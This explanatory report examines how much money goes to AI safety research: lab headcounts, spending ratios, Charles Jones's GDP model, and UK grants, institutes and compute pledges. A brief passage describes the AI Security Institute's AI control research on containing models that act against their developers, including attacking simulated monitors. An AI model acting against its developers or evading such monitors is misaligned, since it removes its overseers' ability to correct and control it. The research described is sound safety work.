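Companies publish little about their safety budgets, so outsiders often count staff instead. In a March Bloomberg Opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

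Individual companies differ widely from the average. xAI reportedly had two or three safety staff and OpenAI about 200, which leaves roughly 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. The count is one columnist's rough estimate, with no stated definition of a safety role. It leaves out people who do safety work part of the time and may include some who do moderation or policy. It is still the best public figure for the four companies, and the true number would have to be several times higher for safety staff to make up even a fifth of the workforce.

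The share may also be falling. OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce to 8,000 people by the end of 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a commentary on the column. If its safety staff stayed at 200, they would make up 2.5% of the company.

Counting publications has a serious bias, though it looks more objective than counting people. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* sorts the companies' published research by topic, and warns at the start that what it measures is only doubtfully connected to what readers want to know. One commenter explains that the companies don't publish most of their capability work on language models, so safety makes up a larger share of what they publish than of what they do. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its chatbots, which makes its safety share look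 smaller than its rivals'. Another commenter lists many safety results that the analysis missed.

Compute is the biggest unknown. Gan's model starts with 50% of a developer's compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, but the 5% is an assumption. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to the work of its superalignment team, which it later disbanded. Outsiders could not check how much of that compute the researchers received.

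These are the most useful recent figures:

| Whose money | Figure | Period | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | $160m, of which $108m is unconditional | July 2026 | One grant for alignment research | Resolution |
| Philanthropy | $36m | Reported September 2026 | One grant to Redwood Research | Stan |
| Government and partners | £27m | Total after the first 60 grants | The Alignment Project | UK AISI |
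| Companies | 373 of more than 11,000 staff | March 2026 | Full-time safety staff at four developers | Mentat |
| Companies and investors | $285.9bn | 2025 | US private investment in all AI | Stanford HAI |
| US government | $20.4bn | 2013–2024 | Contracts and grants for all AI | Stanford HAI |
| US government | $7.2bn | September 2023 to March 2026 | Money committed under contracts that mention AI | Denford and colleagues |

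### The ratio of 10,000 to one

Advocates of more safety research often say that the world spends $10,000 making AI more powerful for every $1 it spends making it safe. The claim is hard to trace to any calculation. Writers repeat this and similar ratios from one another, several of them by way of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

An early estimate of the ratio was much smaller. In 2017, an answer to the question *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend* put funding for AI research at roughly 100 times funding for AI safety research. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, a later appeal for more alignment funding, gives 1,000 to one. According to Shortform's podcast summary *AI Expert Warns*, the technology critic Tristan Harris has attributed a figure of 2,000 to one to Russell. Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence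 Observatory* gives a range of 200 to 1,200 and adds that the answer depends on how you count.

If each of the 373 company staff costs an employer $400,000 to $800,000 a year in pay and overheads, excluding compute, together they cost about $150m to $300m. Adding the $100m estimate for 2024, if it covers mainly grants, brings safety spending to roughly $250m to $400m a year. If the leading developers spend $100bn a year on research and training, a round figure equal to about a third of US private AI investment in 2025, capability spending is roughly 250 to 400 times safety spending.

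The next table shows how it changes under other definitions. The last row uses a projection of $2.52tn for worldwide AI spending in 2026, which Denford and colleagues cite.

| Capability spending | Safety = $100m (2024 estimate) | Safety = $250m | Safety = $400m |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn: research and training | 1,000 to 1 | 400 to 1 | 250 to 1 |
| $285.9bn: all US private investment in AI | 2,900 to 1 | 1,100 to 1 | 700 to 1 |
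| $2.52tn: all AI spending worldwide | 25,000 to 1 | 10,000 to 1 | 6,300 to 1 |

Spending on capability research is hundreds of times spending on safety research. Getting a ratio of 10,000 to one requires comparing safety research with all spending on AI. That is a poor comparison because the total includes purchases such as a bank's chatbot, which are not attempts to make AI more capable.

Even that ratio may be too high, because the estimate of $250m to $400m for safety research leaves out the compute that companies use for it. If one developer spent $10bn a year on compute and gave 5% of it to safety research, that would be $500m, more than the whole estimate. Adding that $500m would cut the ratio to between 110 and 130 to one. Resolution's grant would also lower it, by an amount that depends on how many years the money has to last. However, $100bn may soon be too low an estimate for capability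 research, if it isn't already, and a higher figure would raise the ratio.

The four developers in Olson's count have about 28 other employees for every safety employee, and many of those others sell products or keep the servers running. The gap in spending is much wider, mainly because so much capability spending goes on chips and electricity.

### The pace of releases and research

Developers were releasing models every few weeks by late 2026. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). After internal safety tests, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).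 OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Release dates make progress look faster than it is, since some new models are cheaper or more specialised versions of existing ones. Algorithmic efficiency is a better measure. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that it improves about sixfold a year, which means it doubles in under five months. At that rate, a developer could match this year's performance next year with a sixth of the compute, or use the same compute to get a better model.

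Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that such improvements have dominated recent growth in model capabilities. If so, freezing capability budgets would not stop capabilities from growing. A spending ratio could stay the same for years while the systems safety researchers have to understand changed several times.

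Safety research is also growing, though the evidence is patchy. *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the research organisation Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. This rise of nearly 60% compares only two months, and more papers do not necessarily mean more progress.

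Funders can now approve grants almost as fast as developers release models. Resolution went from its first conversation with Coefficient Giving to a confirmed grant in six weeks, slightly less time than Google took to release those four models. Recruiting a research team and getting results will take much longer, and Coefficient has made part of the money conditional on hiring.

Future growth in safety funding depends heavily on the companies that safety researchers worry about. Stan reported in September 2026 that the next wave of donations depended on AI companies going public. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) notes that Anthropic has since done so, and employees and early investors who sell shares may give away some of the proceeds. Chen also asked people who know the field how likely the frontier developers are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two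 years. One relayed an AI model's estimate of 10% but said their own guess would have been higher. Such a crash would shrink many donors' fortunes as well as the companies' budgets. Public funding would be less exposed, although a government might also cut research in the recession that followed.

### Why equal spending is not the target

A ratio of 300 to one may well reflect neglect, but the ratio alone can't establish that. The 2017 answer compares AI with civil engineering, where keeping a bridge up is part of building it, and calls it odd to spend only 1% of the effort on making a system do what it should. The comparison is persuasive about priorities, but it can't determine the right percentage, because safety and capability work need different resources.

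Capability research is expensive largely because it includes training the models, whereas safety researchers can often study a model that someone else has already paid for. Resolution, for instance, plans to buy a lot of compute but do no large training runs. If a developer spends $1bn training a model and another team spends $10m finding out how to control it, the 100-to-one ratio doesn't show whether the $10m was enough or far too little. That depends on what the next $10m would have achieved.

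Under Samuelson's rule, the right amount of funding for safety research depends on the benefit from the last dollar spent on it, regardless of how much anyone spends on capability. The economist Charles Jones takes this approach in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), which starts from the size of the risk and the value of the lives it threatens.

Gan notes that a 2024 paper led by Yoshua Bengio called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That would allow at most two dollars of other research for each dollar spent on these areas. A fixed share is easy to announce and gives outsiders something to ask about, but it rewards companies for relabelling existing work. A developer could move its moderators and security engineers into the safety budget and come much closer to the target without doing any new research.

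The ratio of capability to safety spending can also improve while safety funding falls. If a crash cut capability spending from $100bn to $20bn and safety spending from $400m to $200m, the ratio would fall from 250:1 to 100:1, even though safety researchers had lost half their funding. They might still be better off if capabilities then grew slowly enough to give them more time.

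## How much a country should spend on reducing AI risk

To apply Samuelson's rule to AI, a government has to put a money value on reducing the risk of catastrophe. The economist Charles Jones estimated this value in 2025 with the methods that US regulators use for road safety and air pollution. He concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce extinction risk from AI is justified in most cases. For the United States, that is more than $310bn a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school.

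### What a lower risk of death is worth

Regulators rely on a number called the value of a statistical life, which is not the price of any particular person. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10m to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10m. US agencies get their numbers mainly from the extra wages that people earn in dangerous jobs, as Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

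Jones values a statistical life at $10m, which is low by current US standards. The US Department of Transportation recommends $14.2m for 2025. In January 2026, however, the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on health benefits in an air pollution rule because it thought its old method conveyed too much certainty, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* replies that regulators have always had to work with uncertain estimates.

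If a life is valued at $10m, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's US GDP per head (about $86,000). Spread over two decades, this comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. That is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, so the figure should be lower if the spending removes only part of it.

Covid-19 is a second benchmark. The disease had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, mostly through reduced economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

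In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) also points out that a country that prevents extinction protects everybody, whereas people who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. Both benchmarks treat extinction as no worse than the sum of the individual deaths, and Chevalier doubts that societies value it that way.

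### The model

Jones lets one person stand for the whole population. The person has an income, y, spends x of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. At the end of a period of T years, AI causes extinction with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. A person who survives enjoys the rest of their life, worth V. The person chooses x to make this as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

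Here u is the satisfaction that consumption brings, and β reduces the value of later years because they are further off. The best x is the point where one more dollar of lost consumption hurts exactly as much as the extra safety helps. Jones rearranges that condition into a product of three numbers:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

The share of income spent on safety is s. The responsiveness of risk to spending, η, is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life, v, is measured in years of consumption.

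Jones gets a rough answer by using values he considers low. He sets the risk at 1%. A life worth $10m is about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000, so v is 180. He sets η at 0.01, which means that 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, and s is also about 1.8%. Surveys and wage data support the life value and the risk estimate, but Jones defends his η only as plausible.

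In reality η changes with the budget, because the easiest risks to remove go first. The full model therefore uses a curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

The risk is δ₀ with no spending, and spending can remove at most a share φ of it. N is the number of people paying, and α is how effective their money is. Jones sets α using ξ, the share of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent one year's GDP on the problem.

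| | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share that money can remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10m | $5m–$15m |
| Years until the danger arrives (T) | 10 | 5–20 |

In the baseline case, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk. Spending a year's GDP would halve that removable part and bring the total risk down to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP would bring it to 0.625%. The baseline puts no value on future generations.

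### Results

At baseline, the best budget in Jones's model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. These are the results when one assumption changes at a time:

| Change from baseline | Best budget, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
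| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Value of a life is $5m | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Better technology for reducing risk can lower the amount a country should spend, because a smaller sum then removes most of the removable risk. This happens, for example, when spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80% of that risk.

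The baseline answer is about nine times the rough answer of 1.8% because η is much higher. On Jones's curve, η is 0.275 at the best budget, more than 27 times the value used in the rough calculation. A somewhat lower remaining risk and a lower value of life partly offset the higher η.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges above. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In another 33% it was zero, because the risk was small, the spending did little, or both. With everything else at baseline, the best budget under Jones's formulas rises abruptly, from zero if the risk is below about 0.24% to 8.3% of GDP if it is 0.5%.

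In the last row of the table, Jones adds a modest amount of altruism. He supposes that people today care about one future generation as large as their own, and that each of its members has twice as much life to lose as a 40-year-old. This raises the average budget across the simulations to 18.4% and cuts the share of runs with no spending to 15%. Many longtermists (people who give great importance to the distant future) would give future generations far more weight than this.

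### Two problems with the arithmetic

Jones offers a shortcut that is easier to follow than the full model:

s ≈ (willingness to pay) − 1/(ξT)

A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have 30 left when the danger arrives in ten years, so Jones reduces the value of life to $7.5m. After discounting, that is about 120 years of consumption. Spending can remove half of a 1% risk, which is worth 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 60% of a year's GDP. Subtracting the shortcut's second term, 1/(0.5 × 10) = 20%, gives 40% of GDP, far above the full model's 15.8%.

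The shortcut is accurate only for small budgets, because it understates how quickly the returns to spending fall and ignores that each further sacrifice hurts more as consumption shrinks. If a country spent 40% of GDP for ten years, only a sixteenth of the removable risk would be left, and by Jones's formulas the last dollar would buy less than ten cents' worth of safety. With a risk of 0.5%, the shortcut gives 10%, reasonably close to the correct 8.3%.

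The full model has a more serious problem. The most that people would pay in total to remove all of the removable risk is 60% of a year's GDP. Yet spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of a year's GDP, more than twice that limit, and removes only two-thirds of the risk.

The cause appears to be that the model includes the effect of ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. Including all ten years of lost consumption has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. At baseline, the first dollar then buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best budget is zero. The best budget is 8.3% when the risk is 5%, rather than 0.5%, and 15.8% when the risk is 10%. The rough estimate of 1.8% also becomes the total for the decade, or about $56bn a year.

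There is still a case for spending after this correction, but it depends much more on the size of the risk. In the survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari lists reasons to distrust such surveys, including the wording of the questions and people's difficulty with small probabilities. Altruism also matters more. If one future generation counts, a 1% risk again justifies spending, at about 5% of GDP.

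### How much risk a dollar removes

A simpler test, which doesn't use the model, is to compare spending with the value of the lives it would save. At $10m a life, $1bn is well spent if it prevents at least 100 expected deaths. The United States has about 340 million people, so counting only American lives, the $1bn would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 3.4 million. A decade of spending at 1% of GDP would cost $3.1tn and would have to lower the risk by about 0.09 percentage points, or nearly a tenth of a 1% risk.

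Nobody knows how much spending on mitigation would reduce AI risk. Jones wrote in slides from August 2025, "Incomplete so far: how effective is mitigation?" Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how safety research affects the monthly chance of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, a developer that put all its compute into safety research would halve the danger every 2.9 months, but that rate is based on forecasters' judgements, not data.

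The nearest thing to evidence is a survey of expert opinion. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe within five years, first if companies and governments carried on as they were, then if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. With those efforts, the average estimate fell by 10 percentage points to 12% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and by 8 points to 9% for misaligned AI.

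These experts evidently think that much of the risk can be removed. But the survey didn't specify a budget, so they may have imagined very different efforts. The survey also counted a million deaths or $100bn in losses as a catastrophe, which is far less severe than extinction.

Shulman and Thornley weigh the costs and benefits of their proposed ten-year US programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which would cost less than $400bn. They judge that it would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives in expectation. Even with a low value of $7m a life and a steep discount for the delay, the benefit is $646bn. Per dollar, their programme lowers the risk of death about 12 times as much as spending does on Jones's baseline curve.

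Their estimate of 0.1 percentage points is also a judgement. They ask the reader to imagine many worlds that fit what is known about this one, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. At most $10bn of the programme's cost over the decade is for AI safety and governance, so the analysis supports spending about $1bn a year on AI. It has little bearing on whether $310bn would be worthwhile.

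Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a number closer to Jones's with a different growth model. They find that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption each year to eliminate AI risk completely, even on the very low estimate of risk they attribute to the computer scientist Yann LeCun. The 10% measures what eliminating the risk would be worth, and a country might spend that much without eliminating it.

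The first few billion dollars may do far more good per dollar than the average, because research fields have a few excellent projects and many weaker ones. Jones's curve does not reflect this difference. It is almost straight at small budgets, so the hundredth billion removes nearly as much risk as the first. Allowing for the difference makes the case for several billion dollars a year much stronger than the case for several hundred billion.

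### How much the field can use

Absorptive capacity is the amount of money that a research field can use well, given its people, compute and management. Jones's model has no such limit, so a dollar in the model buys as much safety in the first year as in the tenth, even if nobody has yet trained the researchers.

Safety research is absorbing money much faster than it used to. Coefficient Giving committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and it expects to pass $1bn in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10m to help him set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Recruiting established mathematicians is one way to expand the supply of researchers without waiting for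 students to graduate.

Even so, 1% of US GDP, or $310bn, is about 310 times what Coefficient expects to give. If its giving tripled every year, it would take more than five years to reach that amount. Coefficient says staff time is its main constraint and that it sees more promising projects than people to work on them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by one of its staff, says a new grantmaker there might direct more than $100m in the first year. At $100m each, it would take 3,100 grantmakers to direct $310bn. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts only a few dozen in the world.

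Some readers of the post doubted that the shortage was real. One named five organisations that could each use another $10m. The grantmaker replied that a group might be able to use more money well but still fall below the funder's standard, or might be waiting for review. Another reader estimated that the field had only about 28 full-time workers for every grantmaker, which does not seem like a shortage. But both sides were arguing about tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and neither claimed that the field could use hundreds of billions.

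Some spending can increase quickly. For example, Coefficient encourages the groups it funds to ask for more compute and to pay higher salaries. But compute helps only if researchers have good experiments to run, and higher pay partly moves the same people between employers. A government that wants to spend much more in five years would do well to start training researchers and grant officers now, because a sudden budget increase would mostly raise prices.

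### When only some countries pay

The model represents everyone with a single person, so it leaves out free riding. Chevalier looks at asteroid defence to see how much countries spend on a benefit that everyone shares. By a generous estimate, the United States spent $3bn on it and halved the risk. If that spending was just worthwhile for Americans, they valued each American life at about $0.75m, a tenth of Jones's $7.5m. Europe spends about half as much per person, and other countries spend almost nothing.

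In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, only 9% of American adults thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence, so lack of public support doesn't explain the small budget. Chevalier suggests instead that people may find tiny probabilities hard to judge, or may not think extinction is as bad as billions of separate deaths. The odds are even more uncertain for AI, because nobody can calculate them from an orbit as they can for an asteroid.

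Free riding can greatly reduce the share of GDP a country should spend. In the version of Jones's model that gives 15.8% of GDP, suppose that only a quarter of people pay. Each payer's money then achieves a quarter as much in total, and the best share for those who pay falls to about 1.5% by Jones's formulas. Chevalier warns that other countries could also respond by taking more risks. If the United States held back its AI development, a poorer country might speed up to get the economic benefits.

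Countries can justify spending more on reducing risk if they share the cost. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1tn project that cuts the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. By their cautious estimate, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

### Spending that is not research

Jones doesn't say how a country should spend the money. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a syndicated New York Times column, suggests the money might pay for computer scientists, computing power, and lawyers and diplomats to negotiate treaties. Jones's slides also mention slowing down, or concentrating on narrow AI for uses such as medical research.

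The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Jones present the paper, thinks the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI progress dramatically. He doesn't expect that to happen, because AI is too valuable. He is too dismissive of research, but the difference between slowing AI and funding research matters for the size of the budget. The 4% of GDP that Covid-19 cost was mostly output that people gave up, and no agency had to find projects to fund with it. Slower AI development could likewise cost a country 1% of GDP without creating a shortage of safety researchers.

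The model can't show whether that trade-off would be worthwhile, because Jones assumes that income grows at the same rate however much a country spends on safety. Slowing AI therefore doesn't reduce growth in the model. Lashkari objects that most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect how fast AI develops, which makes it hard to choose a safety budget and a speed of development separately.

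## Public grants, institutes, computing time and prizes

Push funding pays for research before anyone knows whether it will work, through grants, public institutes or computing time. Pull funding promises payment once someone delivers a result, through prizes or commitments to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. If the research fails, the government loses its money under push funding, and the researchers and their backers lose theirs under pull funding.

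| | Who pays | What they buy | Who judges | Who usually owns the result | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competitive grant** | Government, often with donors | A team's time on a project it proposed | Expert reviewers, before the work starts | The researchers' institution | Good proposals lead nowhere |
| **Public institute** | Government | Staff who can switch projects as AI changes | Its managers and ministers | The state | Staff leave, or companies withhold models |
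| **Computing time** | Government or a company | Experiments too big for a university | Whoever allocates the machines | The researchers | Too few people to use it, or too much reliance on the donor |
| **Prize** | Government or donors | A result that passes a published test | A judge, after the work is done | The winner, unless the rules require publication | Teams pass the test without solving the problem |
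| **Purchase commitment** | Government or donors | A quantity of a product that meets a specification | An independent committee | The seller | Nobody can write the specification, or sellers doubt the promise |

Britain uses all three kinds of push funding for AI safety, so most of the examples here are British.

### Competitive grants

The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI says it assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. It helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60, about one in 13 of the original applications. The 60 projects shared £27m, an average of about £450,000 each.

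One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, using language that people can follow. In another project, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and information could shape an AI system's behaviour. Neither project is likely to increase a company's chatbot sales next year, which is a good reason to fund such work publicly.

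Neutral judges are hard to find because the field is so small. Many of the people who can assess proposals run organisations that need grants or work for the companies whose models raise the safety concerns. The fund's advisory board includes Bengio, the head of Redwood Research and a scientist from Google DeepMind, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI supplied £5.6m, about a fifth of the fund's money.

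The fund has also been unreliable. In February 2026 ministers promised a second round that summer. The AI Security Institute later wrote on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A professor can hardly take on a doctoral student for three or four years based on a single funding round.

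The institute also has a smaller Challenge Fund, which the UK government launched in March 2025 with £5m. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the fund gives £50,000 to £200,000 per project, and applicants get a decision in eight to ten weeks if every stage runs on time. That is quick for a government, although Coefficient Giving needed only six weeks to approve $160m for Resolution. The payment terms may be a bigger obstacle. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A university can wait for its money, but a new non-profit may be unable to pay its staff in the meantime.

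It is too early to say what these grants have achieved. The first Alignment Project awards are less than a year old, and the published figures cover applications and funding, not research findings.

### A programme overtaken by AI progress

Public research programmes can also become outdated before they finish. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government, began its £59m Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. The programme aimed to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper", which would require mathematical evidence that the AI's actions were safe.

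ARIA planned to give £18m, nearly a third of the budget, to a single organisation that would train AI models for this purpose. It funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) set a deadline of 1 October 2025 for these teams and any other applicants.

Then ARIA cancelled the competition. David Dalrymple, who ran the programme, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the required abilities anyway. He expected to reject every applicant. ARIA moved the £18m into software tools for writing and checking mathematical proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency later cancelled a second competition, for uses in physical systems, because fast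 progress had disproved its assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

ARIA was right to stop. A conventional research council, which holds projects to their original plans, might have spent the £18m on something that companies were about to build. But the five teams' proposals were largely wasted, and the programme's purpose and budget both changed. Dalrymple's successor, Ammann, says in the updated plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will therefore concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, which will receive some of the money meant for containing powerful AI.

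The new tools will be open source, so anyone can use them. Dalrymple expects frontier developers to train their models on them, which would make the models better at proving that software is correct. That is useful for safety, but it also means the public is paying for some capability research.

### An institute with its own staff

An institute can assign its staff to a problem as soon as it appears, whereas a funder has to wait for somebody to propose a project. Britain's AI minister said in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, that the AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical experts (Narayan, 2026). In 2025 the institute said its budget was about £66m a year.

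Geoffrey Irving, who left DeepMind for the institute and became its chief scientist, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he had expected most of the technical safety work he cared about to fit better inside a company. Some of it does, such as reinforcement learning at full scale, or research that needs complete access to the internals of the newest models. But he now thinks that company teams work on a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that independent researchers could try the others.

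One example is the institute's research on AI control, the study of ways to contain a model that may be acting against its developers' wishes. No developer had such defences when the research began, so the institute's researchers simulated some and then attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind, though they might well have done so without the institute.

The AI Security Institute has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, even though people often expect public institutes to lose their best staff because governments cannot offer shares in a fast-growing company. Irving calls it his favourite job so far and says he left for family reasons. He also thinks government bureaucracy has become less of a hindrance because the institute gained more freedom by producing good results.

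Philanthropy may now be a closer competitor for staff. Irving's new non-profit, Resolution, also hired researchers from the institute's Alignment Team. Resolution says it pays well above academic and non-profit rates, although it won't match the shares that frontier developers offer.

Money can't fix the institute's dependence on companies for access to their models. Founders Pledge (2026), a charity that advises donors, notes that companies let the British and American institutes test their models voluntarily. A company that disliked one report could be slower to share its next model, and only a legal right of access would remove that threat.

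### Britain's October 2026 package

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced new AI spending, with listed items that add up to £621m, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Two-thirds of this is security spending, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes.

| Item | Public money | Main purpose |
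|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Safety research and model testing |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | Biological defence |
| Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65m | Biological defence |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Cyber defence |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | Cyber defence |
| Other items | £206m | Mainly companies, chips and skills |

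Only the institute's £120m, or 19% of the total, is clearly for safety research. The biosecurity lab will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. This would not stop a chatbot from helping somebody make a pathogen, but it could save many lives if that happened, and it would be just as useful in a natural epidemic.

The Treasury describes the £120m as additional money. Spread over three years, it would add £40m a year, or about 60% of the institute's 2025 budget. Over five years, it would add £24m a year, or 36%. Coefficient Giving, an American donor, has made a single grant to Resolution worth about as much as the whole £120m.

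The government also advertised the biosecurity lab as having up to £300m, but only £100m of that is public money. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) says that OpenAI will provide £100m in compute and credits for its models, and access to the most capable relevant ones. Anthropic will provide up to £100m in credits, access and technical support. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) notes that neither company's contribution is cash.

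Researchers can't use credits to pay a biologist's salary or buy time on a rival company's model. The credits' face value is also higher than their cost to the company and their value to researchers. Suppose a company donates credits worth £100m at its normal prices, but serving those requests would cost it £40m. The donation costs the company £40m, or less if researchers leave some credits unused. If the researchers would have spent only £30m of their own money on the same models, the credits are worth closer to £30m to them.

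Dependence on the donors' credits matters less for the biosecurity lab, which will mostly use the models as tools and so has little reason to hide their flaws. Researchers who use a company's credits to look for dangerous behaviour in that company's models are under more pressure, because they could lose the next donation if they report a damaging result. A public funder can reduce that pressure by paying cash for enough compute to let them finish the work without the company's help.

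### Computing time

Earlier in October, the chipmaker Nvidia pledged $250m of computing to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The pledge is worth $50m a year for five years, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that British cloud companies will supply the computing and researchers won't receive grant payments. Oxford, University College London and Imperial College are among the recipients, but Nvidia had not yet said how it would divide the computing, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026).

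If an advanced chip rents for $3 an hour, $50m pays for about 1,900 chips running day and night for a year. That is plenty for studying existing models and training small ones, but far too little to train a frontier model. The British government's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which opened in 2025, has 5,448 chips and cost £225m. A public machine is expensive and soon out of date, but a company can't withdraw it, and the government decides who uses it.

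Nvidia has a less direct conflict of interest than a frontier developer, because the researchers will be studying other companies' models. But it profits from chip sales, so it would have reason to dislike research that supported a slowdown.

A year of Nvidia's pledge is worth about £37m at face value, more than all the Alignment Project's grants together. The universities will still need money for the salaries of people to run the experiments, which the computing doesn't provide. The Alignment Project combined grants with computing from the start. DIGIT reported that the project would offer up to £5m in cloud credits along with grants of up to £1m.

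### The United States and Canada

The United States has used some of the same instruments with less money. In 2023 the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of university computer science, joined Open Philanthropy in opening a $20m programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. It excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better ordinary performance. Other funders could copy that rule, since scores on many safety tests rise with general capability.

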